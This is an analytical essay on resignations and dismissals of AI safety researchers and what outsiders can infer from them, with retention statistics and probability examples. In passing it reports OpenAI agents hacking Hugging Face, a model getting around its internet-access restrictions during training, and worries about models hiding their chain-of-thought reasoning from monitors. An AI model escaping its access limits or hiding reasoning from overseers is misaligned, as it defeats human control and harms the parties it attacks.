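Brundage's departure in October 2024 was more amicable. He had advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for AGI, and he said neither was ready. He said he wanted to publish more freely and to influence policy from outside the industry. OpenAI moved his team to other groups. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) covered the departure of another safety researcher, Steven Adler, who called the race to AGI a risky gamble.

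### Resignations in 2026

In February 2026 Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left the company and published a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Anthropic had until then mostly gained from departures from OpenAI. According to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026), Sharma said the safety team constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. In the letter, he wrote that he had noticed this in himself and in society as well as at Anthropic, which makes it less of an accusation against the company.

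Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that Sharma did not specify why he was leaving. About two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its pause promise. Nothing Sharma published connects his departure to that decision, though the timing is suggestive. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its safeguards more broadly.

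Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in the same week, and explained in *The New York Times* that she objected to advertising in ChatGPT. She feared that the company would be pressured to exploit what people had confided to it. OpenAI had said that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, but Hitzig questioned whether it would keep that promise once it had a financial reason to break it. She was only partly safety staff, as an economist who had worked on how the company built and priced its models and had helped with early safety policies.

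News emerged in July that Heidecke was leaving his post as OpenAI's head of safety systems. He had joined the company in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and taken charge of safety systems in 2024. His predecessor, Lilian Weng, had left to co-found another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) gives no reason for Heidecke's decision, but it followed a reorganization that put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who received the new title of vice president of research and safety.

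Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the company was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He said publicly that safety staff needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. OpenAI had put safety under a research leader for the second time in less than two years, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

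Chen's argument is reasonable but incomplete. Safety researchers who see a model only when it is nearly finished can do little except object to its release, while those who work alongside its developers may be able to fix a problem early. But a manager responsible for both progress and safety has to settle conflicts between them herself. If the safety teams have no separate leader, a disagreement that would once have reached the chief executive may now end with her.

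Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition makes every leading developer underinvest in safety, and that the problem is not one particular company. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as serious as OpenAI's in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

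Benton complains that the public cannot see what happens inside AI companies, so a developer could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing. He does not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. By going to METR, he gave up any say in Anthropic's decisions but might gain some influence over several companies, if they give METR access.

Coxon's resignation in early September attracted far more attention, although he wasn't safety staff. He had spent three years researching AI training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. His work made the systems more capable. Coxon wrote that companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither of his employers was acting responsibly (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our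 lives'*).

He thought that OpenAI's staff had not really grasped how much was at stake for civilization, but that Anthropic's staff understood this well and were still "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no competitor to be as careful. Zarkesh later described Anthropic in much the same way.

*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's post and grew further when the heads of AI companies themselves called for a slowdown. The surge was partly due to timing, as METR had published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack less than two weeks before the post. Coxon said that its findings had shocked him.

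Robinson resigned from OpenAI about three weeks after Coxon left Anthropic. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* adds that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI assesses and manages dangerous capabilities. OpenAI thus lost the person who probably best understood what some of its written commitments were meant to say.

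In an essay for *The Atlantic*, Robinson blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, and did not ask for another rule. OpenAI releases systems, watches what goes wrong and then improves its safeguards. Robinson argued that this trial-and-error method more or less guarantees errors, which become more dangerous as the systems become more capable. He gave the example of a model that got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The monitoring system should have shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted people.

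He compared this with a nuclear power station, where engineers add layers of protection so that one mistake or broken part doesn't lead to disaster. OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. It also said, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. The company had paused training several times that year. Robinson objected that it tended to act after something had gone wrong.

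### The disputed dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang the same week Robinson resigned. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on reading an AI model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write while working on a problem. People can read these steps to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. By summer 2026, the researchers feared that new designs would let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

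In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal for OpenAI and its competitors to commit to not using designs that hide this reasoning. Balesni says the company allowed him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, who had written a similar proposal. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help.

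On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

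The researchers say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Korbak says managers told him he had communicated with a third party through unapproved channels, and he replies that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

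OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a note, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns". They also praised the researchers' work and agreed that the whole industry needed to commit to preserving people's ability to monitor models. A spokeswoman said the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself.

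Outsiders can't settle the dispute. OpenAI has given no details of the alleged breach, though companies often have legal reasons to keep such details private. The researchers have an obvious interest in presenting themselves as punished for their principles. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to *The Information*. Using disappearing messages is consistent with hiding a leak, but Korbak says it is a basic security precaution throughout Silicon Valley.

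The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up, whatever the reason for the dismissals. Korbak says former colleagues told him they had become afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. Wang wrote that people who did either "could be next, without being told why" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Employees who don't know which conversations led to the dismissals may avoid all such conversations. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

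Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024 had led to a similar dispute. OpenAI accused him of leaking. He later said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers to get their comments, after removing anything sensitive. He believed the company was really angry about a memo he had written warning the board about poor security. In both cases, the alleged offence was close to the person's normal work, because safety researchers often need advice or scrutiny from people outside the company.

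In June 2026 Meta hired the founders of the security start-up Virtue AI, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, and members of their team. An internal memo described keeping AI agents safe and reliable as "foundational", according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*. Four months later Meta let the group go. Its spokesman blamed clashing work styles and said the company remained focused on safety, according to Gold's *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (2026).

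Nobody has publicly linked these departures to a broken promise. The team, which Meta hired all at once, may simply have had trouble fitting in, like the acquired employees in Kim's study. Meta lost a whole group of people who knew how to test AI systems for weaknesses, but they had been there too briefly to shape its practices.

### Arrivals and retention

OpenAI has also gained safety staff since the losses of 2024, including Korbak and Balesni. Korbak had worked at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The company hired a new head of preparedness in 2026, and Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who had left in 2021, recently joined its board. Robinson cited Christiano's warnings about losing control of AI to support his own case, so at least one director shares some of the fears of those who left.

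No public figures compare the number of safety staff who join each developer with the number who leave. In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire published figures for all employees, based largely on LinkedIn profiles. The last column of the table converts SignalFire's two-year retention rates into yearly departure rates, assuming that people leave at a constant rate.

| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent departures per year |
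|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

Anthropic therefore retained staff better than OpenAI did, but only slightly better than DeepMind. The figures predate the events of 2026 and don't separate safety researchers from other staff. LinkedIn profiles are also imperfect records, because some people update them late or leave out their actual job.

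SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. For moves between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. If these are simple counts of moves, part of the imbalance comes from the companies' different sizes. Suppose one company has 2,000 engineers and another has 500, and 2 percent of each company's engineers move to the other. Forty will leave the larger company and ten the smaller, a ratio of 4 to 1, although engineers at both are equally likely to move.

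Engineers may also have chosen Anthropic for its fast growth or its valuable shares. The ratios cover all engineers, whatever their views on safety. The evidence on safety staff is limited to a few well-known cases, such as Leike and Schulman.

### From one developer to another

When a safety researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, the industry still employs her. Suppose that 300 of one developer's 1,000 employees care strongly about the risks of AI, as do 300 of a competitor's 500. If 50 of these people move from the larger company to the smaller one, the share of employees who care strongly falls from 30% to about 26% at the larger company and rises from 60% to about 64% at the smaller one, while the share across the two companies stays at 40%.

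| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Larger company | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 250 of 950 (26%) |
| Smaller company | 300 of 500 (60%) | 350 of 550 (64%) |
| Both together | 600 of 1,500 (40%) | 600 of 1,500 (40%) |

If 50 employees who worry about AI products move from a larger company to a smaller one, the industry still employs as many concerned people as before. But this is little comfort to anyone relying on the larger company's commitments, because those employees can no longer press it from inside to keep its promises. After Leike joined Anthropic, for example, he could no longer argue inside OpenAI for the computing power it had promised his team.

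Anthropic gained people who might defend its commitments, but they may also have made the company more uniform. People who left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders are likely to add to the distrust of competitors that Zarkesh described. Moving believers to the more cautious company could therefore strengthen both its safety research and its conviction that it has to stay ahead.

People who join an outside evaluator do leave the developers' staff. If the 50 employees in the example had joined METR instead, the two companies together would have 550 concerned employees rather than 600. Access would largely determine what they could achieve from outside. OpenAI let METR conduct a limited inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had worried that METR would see too little. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety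 systems from inside the company. According to METR, OpenAI redacted some of the findings that it could share.

At about the same time, Anthropic announced an arrangement that gives METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal tools, but not to the designs of its models. An evaluator with this access may see more than many employees do. But it can't threaten to stop building the product, as an employee can, and the company can end the arrangement.

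Staff move in both directions between AI companies and the organizations that test AI systems. Korbak and Balesni came to OpenAI from such organizations, and Benton left Anthropic for one. People who know both sides may make it easier for them to work together, but OpenAI's dispute with its three researchers shows that such contacts can easily arouse suspicion.

### The employees who stayed

Many people who share the leavers' fears have kept their jobs. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI developers (more than 1,300 according to Nolan) signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The signatories called for the means to deliberately slow automated AI development so that safety research could keep up. Wang signed a few months before OpenAI dismissed her.

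Far more people signed the letter than have resigned with a public warning. Even if Kokotajlo's 14 leavers and everyone in the table had left for the same reason, the letter would have dozens of signatories for each of them. Signing is much easier than resigning, and some signatories may have thought about it for only a few minutes, but they still signed a request that could delay their own employers' products.

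Some of the concerned employees who stayed are senior. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior the employee, "the more concerned they are". He thought companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

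Benton describes the same dilemma among his former colleagues. They can stop and perhaps be replaced by someone less conscientious, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. Hubinger and Marks could post their warnings openly and keep their jobs, which shows that Anthropic tolerated public warnings from senior staff, although it may have accepted a warning about the whole industry more readily than an accusation that the company had broken its word.

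The July letter was likewise addressed to the industry. An employee can sign it because she wants every developer to slow down together, and still oppose a promise that would make her own company slow down alone. Anthropic's leaders raised much the same objection to slowing down alone when they dropped their promise to pause. In September, Amodei and Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing the most advanced research. By then, employees at their companies who called for a coordinated slowdown were agreeing with their chief executive's public position.

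## How much a wave of departures tells an outsider

An outsider can't judge whether safety staff are leaving an AI developer unusually fast without knowing how many would have left anyway. SignalFire (2025) put OpenAI's two-year retention at 67 percent. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months and five in a year. Kokotajlo counted about 14 departures among OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI safety staff, most of them within eight months.

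### Could it have been chance?

Suppose that each of n people leaves with the same probability, p, whatever the others do. The probability that exactly k of them leave is then

C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. Adding up the results for k from 14 to 30 gives the chance that a group of 30 loses at least 14. Eight months is a third of two years, so the probability of staying that long is the cube root of 0.67, or 0.875, and p is 0.125. For a full year, p is 0.18.

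| Yearly departure rate | Period | Expected departures out of 30 | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 8 months | 3.7 | 1 in 220,000 |
| 18% | 12 months | 5.4 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 30% | 8 months | 6.3 | 1 in 620 |
| 30% | 12 months | 9.0 | 1 in 25 |

The lower rows use the rough rate at which Brundage's co-authors left OpenAI. Neither rate quite fits, because SignalFire's rate covers all kinds of employees and the co-authors' rate includes the group that left to found Anthropic.

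The result also depends heavily on the number of departures, and Kokotajlo gave only approximate figures. If 12 people had left in eight months instead of 14, the chance of that happening at the company's average rate would be about 1 in 7,100, thirty times higher than for 14. Some counts also include people whom OpenAI dismissed.

A more serious problem is that colleagues don't decide independently whether to leave. Suppose that in nine out of ten eight-month periods, each person has a 9.4 percent chance of leaving, but in the tenth a reorganization or a leader's exit raises everyone's chance to 40 percent. The average is still 12.5 percent, but the chance of losing at least 14 people rises from 1 in 220,000 to about 1 in 35. OpenAI's safety staff went through such a period in 2024, when both leaders of the Superalignment team resigned and the company closed the team.

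People also tend to notice a team after it has shrunk. An outsider who followed 40 teams, each with an independent 1 in 35 chance of such a loss, would have a 69 percent chance of seeing at least one. This matters less for OpenAI's safety staff, because many people were watching them before the departures began.

### From a wave to a judgement about the firm

Ordinary turnover is therefore unlikely to explain the departures from OpenAI, but that doesn't show that the company was weakening its commitments. A competitor's recruiting drive could empty a team just as fast. An outsider needs to know how much more often such waves occur at firms that are weakening their commitments than at firms that aren't.

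Nobody has measured how much a wave of departures tells an outsider, so the numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 firms, 300 are weakening their commitments, and 60 percent of those have a wave of departures. Of the other 700, 20 percent do. That makes 180 waves in the first group and 140 in the second. Seeing a wave therefore raises an outsider's estimate of the chance that a firm is weakening its commitments from 30 percent to 56 percent (180 out of 320).

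The same calculation is shorter with odds. The odds start at 3 to 7, and the wave multiplies them by three because it is three times as likely at a firm that is weakening its commitments as at one that is not. The new odds are 9 to 7, or 56 percent. Someone who started at 10 percent would end at 25, and someone who started at 50 would end at 75, so two people can read the same news correctly and still disagree. The absence of a wave is also evidence, and in this example it lowers the probability from 30 percent to 18.

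Resignations with a common cause are not separate pieces of evidence, so it would be a mistake to multiply the odds by three again for each one. Doing so would raise the probability from 30 percent to 92 after three resignations, and produce odds of about two million to one after 14.

If a respected leader resigns and a colleague would follow him out of any firm, her exit tells an outsider nothing more about this one. If she would instead follow him with a probability of 80 percent when the firm was weakening its commitments and 50 percent when it wasn't, her exit multiplies the odds that it is weakening them by 1.6. The two resignations together then raise the probability to 67 percent, compared with 79 percent if they had been independent. Kokotajlo thought his colleagues had given up individually, which makes a pact unlikely, but people who never discuss leaving can still react to the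 same event.

The opinions of those who stay aren't independent either. Kokotajlo told Goldman that majority opinion and staff incentives shape which views seem reasonable inside a company. Several hundred contented employees may therefore be much weaker evidence than several hundred independent opinions would be.

### Giving up money to leave

Some exits deserve more weight than others. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a difficult or expensive act can convey something that words cannot. A degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if she learned nothing useful, provided that less able people find studying too hard to be worth the effort.

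A resignation can be evidence of sincerity if sincere people will give up money that others won't. Suppose an employee must give up $2 million in shares to keep the right to criticize her former employer. If she believes the public needs her warning, she may value that right at $3 million. A colleague who mostly wants attention may value it at $200,000, so he would sign away the right and keep his shares. If the shares were worth only $100,000, both would refuse to sign, and an outsider couldn't tell them apart.

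Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement is the clearest case. Time puts the shares at stake at about $2 million, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* reports his estimate that they made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. If that total included the shares, the family had only about $350,000 in other assets. He may have kept the shares, since Quartz reports that OpenAI told CNBC it had never taken vested shares from anyone, including people who refused to sign. But his refusal is still evidence of his sincerity, because he expected to lose them at the time.

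Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He could have waited, collected some shares and then published the same warning. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticized just as strongly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he was leaving the industry, so a better offer from a competitor doesn't explain his decision.

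All this is good evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote, but little evidence about whether Anthropic had broken a promise. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise on safety, but feared it would cut corners later under pressure to win the race. Someone with his view of the technology might resign from a firm that had kept every promise. Prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li have called fears like his overblown, and a reader who agrees with them can believe Coxon was sincere without thinking worse of Anthropic.

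The financial cost of leaving also depends on the company's rules. OpenAI made new employees wait six months for their first shares until it dropped the rule in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). An employee who left OpenAI after four months would now probably give up less than Coxon did, so resigning would be weaker evidence of conviction.

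Shares can also influence people after they leave. A researcher named Ho, who left OpenAI to start a company, told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up OpenAI shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth. A former employee in that position has a reason not to say anything that might lower the shares' value, even if he never signed an agreement to keep quiet.

### What silence meant at OpenAI

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreement made it very hard to learn anything from the silence of people who had left. It banned them from criticizing the company for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach, according to the Vox report that Willison (2024) quotes. People who signed could still lose their vested shares if they later broke the terms. Whistleblower Network News relays Vox's finding that few employees would talk about the company publicly, partly for this reason.

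Agreements that restrict what former employees can say make their silence less informative. Suppose 100 people have left a company, half of them because they had lost trust in it. If they are free to speak and 40 of those 50 say so, the silent group has ten people who lost trust and 50 who didn't, so the chance that a silent leaver lost trust is 17 percent. If an agreement allows only five to speak, the silent group has 45 who lost trust and 50 who didn't, and the chance is 47 percent, almost the same as the 50 percent an outsider would have guessed before hearing anything.

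Because the agreement was secret, outsiders didn't know to discount the silence. They might have used the first calculation when the second was correct.

Altman took the blame for the provision about cancelling shares but denied having known about it, in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Leaked documents suggest he did know, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*.

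When OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism in 2024, it also released former employees from it, unless the promise not to criticize was mutual. Outsiders can therefore infer somewhat more from a former employee's silence than they could before. But former employees still have to keep the company's secrets. Kokotajlo never signed the exit agreement, yet the confidentiality terms he accepted when he was hired still prevent him from telling everything he knows. A former employee who gives no details of a broken promise may have none, or may not be free to give them.

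### What the law protects

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI's dangers without reprisals. California granted part of this in a law, SB 53, that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law itself, to state or federal authorities or to someone in the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

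SB 53 makes some promises easier to defend because it requires large frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An employee who sees her company ignoring its framework can report a violation. But the company may rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so SB 53 offers little help to staff whose employer drops a promise openly. A company that breaks other promises, such as by putting ads in its chatbot or giving a research team too little computing power, may well be acting lawfully.

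The law doesn't protect an employee who takes her concerns to a journalist, and it might not cover someone like Coxon, who trained models. But a safety researcher who can use it to report a breach confidentially has less need to quit in public. A decline in public exits could therefore mean that companies are behaving better or that complaints now go to the California attorney general.

### Other reasons to leave

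Competitors' offers can draw away most of a team even when its employer has broken no promise. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) reports that only three of the 14 researchers who wrote Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama model still worked there by August 2025. That is a loss of about 46 percent a year over roughly two and a half years. OpenAI's safety staff were leaving at a yearly rate of about 61 percent if the 14 departures Kokotajlo reported all happened within eight months, and 47 percent if they took a year. The Llama researchers may be an extreme example, but they show that people with rare skills can leave much faster than a company's average employee.

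The sums are large enough to matter even to well-paid people. Microsoft reportedly offered some recruits nearly $2 million in stock when they joined, about as much as Kokotajlo stood to lose. Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because he thought matching them would be unfair to Anthropic's other staff, so a company can also lose people by sticking to its principles about pay.

The leaver's next job helps identify these cases. A move to a better-paid job at a competitor is weak evidence of a broken promise, while a move to a small nonprofit is stronger evidence. Leike's move to Anthropic is harder to interpret because he made a specific complaint about OpenAI but also joined a fast-growing competitor.

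People who are worn out and people who resign on principle both often leave without a better job to go to, so an outsider can't tell them apart by their next job. The two causes can also overlap, as when a researcher is exhausted from spending a year asking for computing power that her company had promised.

Wealth mostly affects when people leave, because they tend to wait until their shares vest or they can sell them. Mills notes that researchers who resigned from Google over safety had worked there for years and had presumably received their stock. If money explains a wave, long-serving people in every department, not just the safety team, should leave soon after a vesting date or a share sale.

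A reorganization should mainly affect the teams whose managers or tasks have changed, and some of their members will move to other teams, as several of OpenAI's Superalignment researchers did. But a reorganization doesn't rule out that the firm is weakening its commitments, because a company that has promised a team resources can end the promise by closing the team.

### Before or after the breach

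A resignation tells an outsider most if it reveals a breach that the company has not admitted. Leike left after his team had gone short of computing power, and few outsiders would have known about the shortage if he had kept quiet. The Google employees who resigned in 2026 also left after the event, but Google had removed its weapons pledge from its website more than a year earlier, so outsiders could already see that the company had dropped it. The resignations showed that some staff still cared about the pledge.

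Sharma's resignation did come before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but nobody could have used his vague letter to predict the change.

The date of a resignation can also mislead, because people take a long time to decide. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he began thinking about leaving OpenAI before the board crisis of November 2023. The removal of three directors who cared about AGI safety "sealed the deal", but he didn't quit until the following April. An outsider who looked for a broken promise in the weeks before he left would have missed the earlier events that led to his decision.

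When an employee leaves before a firm breaks a promise, she may have seen the breach coming, or her departure may have made the promise easier to break. Outsiders could treat the departure as a warning in either case, but persuading her to stay would help prevent the breach only in the second. Economists have tried to distinguish between these explanations in the case of company directors.

### Directors who leave early

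Independent directors sit on a company's board without working for the company. They have good access to information and a reputation to protect, so they may resign if they expect a scandal. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2017), in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, tested whether trouble follows when these directors leave.

A 2015 draft of the study covers 7,154 departures of directors from American companies between 1999 and 2010. Most had ordinary explanations, above all age, so Fahlenbrach and colleagues built a statistical model of how likely each director was to stay another year. They called a departure a surprise if the model had estimated that chance at above 75 percent. About 30 percent of departures were surprises, depending on the details of the model.

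The researchers then looked for bad events in the following 12 months: an earnings restatement involving irregularities, a fraud lawsuit by shareholders, an acquisition that investors disliked, or an extreme fall in the share price. At least one of these happened in 18.8 percent of the company-years in the sample. A surprise departure raised the probability by about 3 percentage points. Expected departures did not predict these events, and the effect disappeared when all departures were counted together. An outsider who counts exits without first removing the predictable ones may therefore miss a real signal.

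But that signal is weak. A rise from about 19 percent to 22 percent multiplies the odds of trouble by only 1.2, whereas the invented example used a factor of three. If a safety researcher's exit were no more informative than a director's, it would raise a 30 percent probability of trouble to 34 percent. A wave of exits could be stronger evidence than one director's departure, but the result is a reason not to assume a factor of three.

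To test whether the departures caused the trouble, Fahlenbrach and colleagues examined 124 director deaths. A death removes a board member just as a resignation does, but it isn't a response to an expected lawsuit. They found no significant increase in bad events after these deaths, and concluded that directors who resign unexpectedly tend to anticipate trouble. With so few deaths, the test could easily have missed a modest harmful effect of losing a director. A board can also replace one member more easily than a company can replace half of its safety researchers.

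Directors' explanations for leaving help little in identifying these cases. Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Bar-Hava and others, which found that directors generally don't give the true reason. Polite farewells from staff leaving AI developers may be no more reliable, even when no agreement forbids criticism.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues also suggest structuring directors' pay so that they lose more money by quitting ahead of bad news, because companies lose experienced directors when they need them most. If an AI developer did the same for safety staff, fewer might leave during a crisis, and outsiders would have better reason to believe the ones who did. But staff who quit for reasons of conscience would also lose more money.

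### Engineers who leave

Ordinary employees' departures are informative too. Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu (2021), in *Information dispersion across employees and stock returns*, used the online CVs of more than a million people who had worked for large American companies. They calculated each company's monthly net outflow, which is the number of people who left minus the number who joined, as a share of its staff.

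In a 2020 draft, Agrawal and colleagues describe a strategy of buying shares each month in the 25 percent of companies with the lowest net outflow of staff and betting against the 25 percent with the highest. After allowing for known influences on share prices, this strategy would have earned about 0.42 percent a month, or 5 percent a year. Departures were more informative to investors than hires, presumably because insiders know more about a company than applicants do.

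Who left also mattered, since the movements of engineers, scientists and middle managers predicted returns and those of office administrators, finance staff and consultants did not. Agrawal and colleagues think that people close to production notice problems early, and found that a high outflow preceded higher costs but not lower sales. By the same reasoning, safety researchers should be the first to notice if a company starts skipping safety tests, and an outsider should learn more from their departures than from the company's overall turnover.

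The link was also stronger at companies whose finances were harder for investors to judge. In the three years after a company went public, the strategy earned about 1.1 percent a month. AI developers are secretive about much of their work, so outsiders may learn more from staff movements there than at a more open company.

Agrawal and colleagues also surveyed people in their data about why they had left. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 169 who answered rated the importance of their employer's future prospects at 4.4 on average, and personal circumstances at 3.6. Only about 16 percent of recipients responded. They were also explaining their decisions in hindsight, and may have found it more flattering to say they had foreseen the company's decline than to say they had wanted a shorter commute.

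Companies with the highest net outflow of staff returned an average of about 1.5 percent a month, compared with 1.8 percent for those with the lowest, which means many companies did well while people were leaving them. An investor can profit from a small average difference like this by spreading money over hundreds of companies, but someone watching a single AI developer has only one case to judge.

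Applying these findings about profits to promises is also risky, because a firm that drops a costly commitment may earn more afterwards, and its share price may rise as its safety staff leave. The studies support the narrower idea that people inside a company act on information that outsiders lack. Nobody has tested whether safety researchers foresee broken promises as well as engineers foresee higher costs.

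### Data that would sharpen the signal

The simplest improvement would be to compare the departure rate of safety staff with that of their colleagues. In the example of 1,000 firms, 320 had a wave of departures among safety staff, and an outsider would need to find out whether the rest of each company was losing people at the same rate.

| Who left | Firms weakening their commitments | Other firms | Chance that the firm is weakening them |
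|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff only | 135 | 35 | 79% |
| Staff throughout the company | 45 | 105 | 30% |
| All waves together | 180 | 140 | 56% |

A wave confined to safety staff now raises the probability from 30 percent to 79 percent, while a company-wide wave leaves it at 30 percent. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but companies could supply real ones from their personnel records. They would need to decide who counts as safety staff before anyone leaves, because a difference of two departures, like the one between Kokotajlo's count and Transformer's, changed the result of the binomial calculation thirtyfold.

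The records should distinguish resignations, dismissals and moves to other teams, and should include new hires. A team that loses 14 people and recruits 14 equally experienced ones has been disrupted, but may still be able to do its job. It would also help to know each leaver's length of service and next employer, and whether they left just after a vesting date.

Companies could publish their exit agreements, how many people signed them, and what those people would have lost by refusing. Outsiders would then know how much to infer from former employees' silence. Anonymous surveys could show whether current employees, including those who believe in the company's commitments and have decided to stay, think it is keeping particular promises.

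In a team of 30, even a short table of reasons for leaving could reveal who gave which reason. An outside evaluator could instead interview people as they leave and publish only totals that combine several companies or years. The delay would make the figures less useful as a warning, but people would have less reason to give polite answers.

Outsiders can check some promises without any information about staff. Kokotajlo complained of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research about AGI's risks, and anyone can count the safety papers a company publishes, though not the ones it blocks. If OpenAI had reported every quarter how much computing power its Superalignment team received, outsiders could have compared the figure with the 20 percent it had promised, months before Leike resigned.
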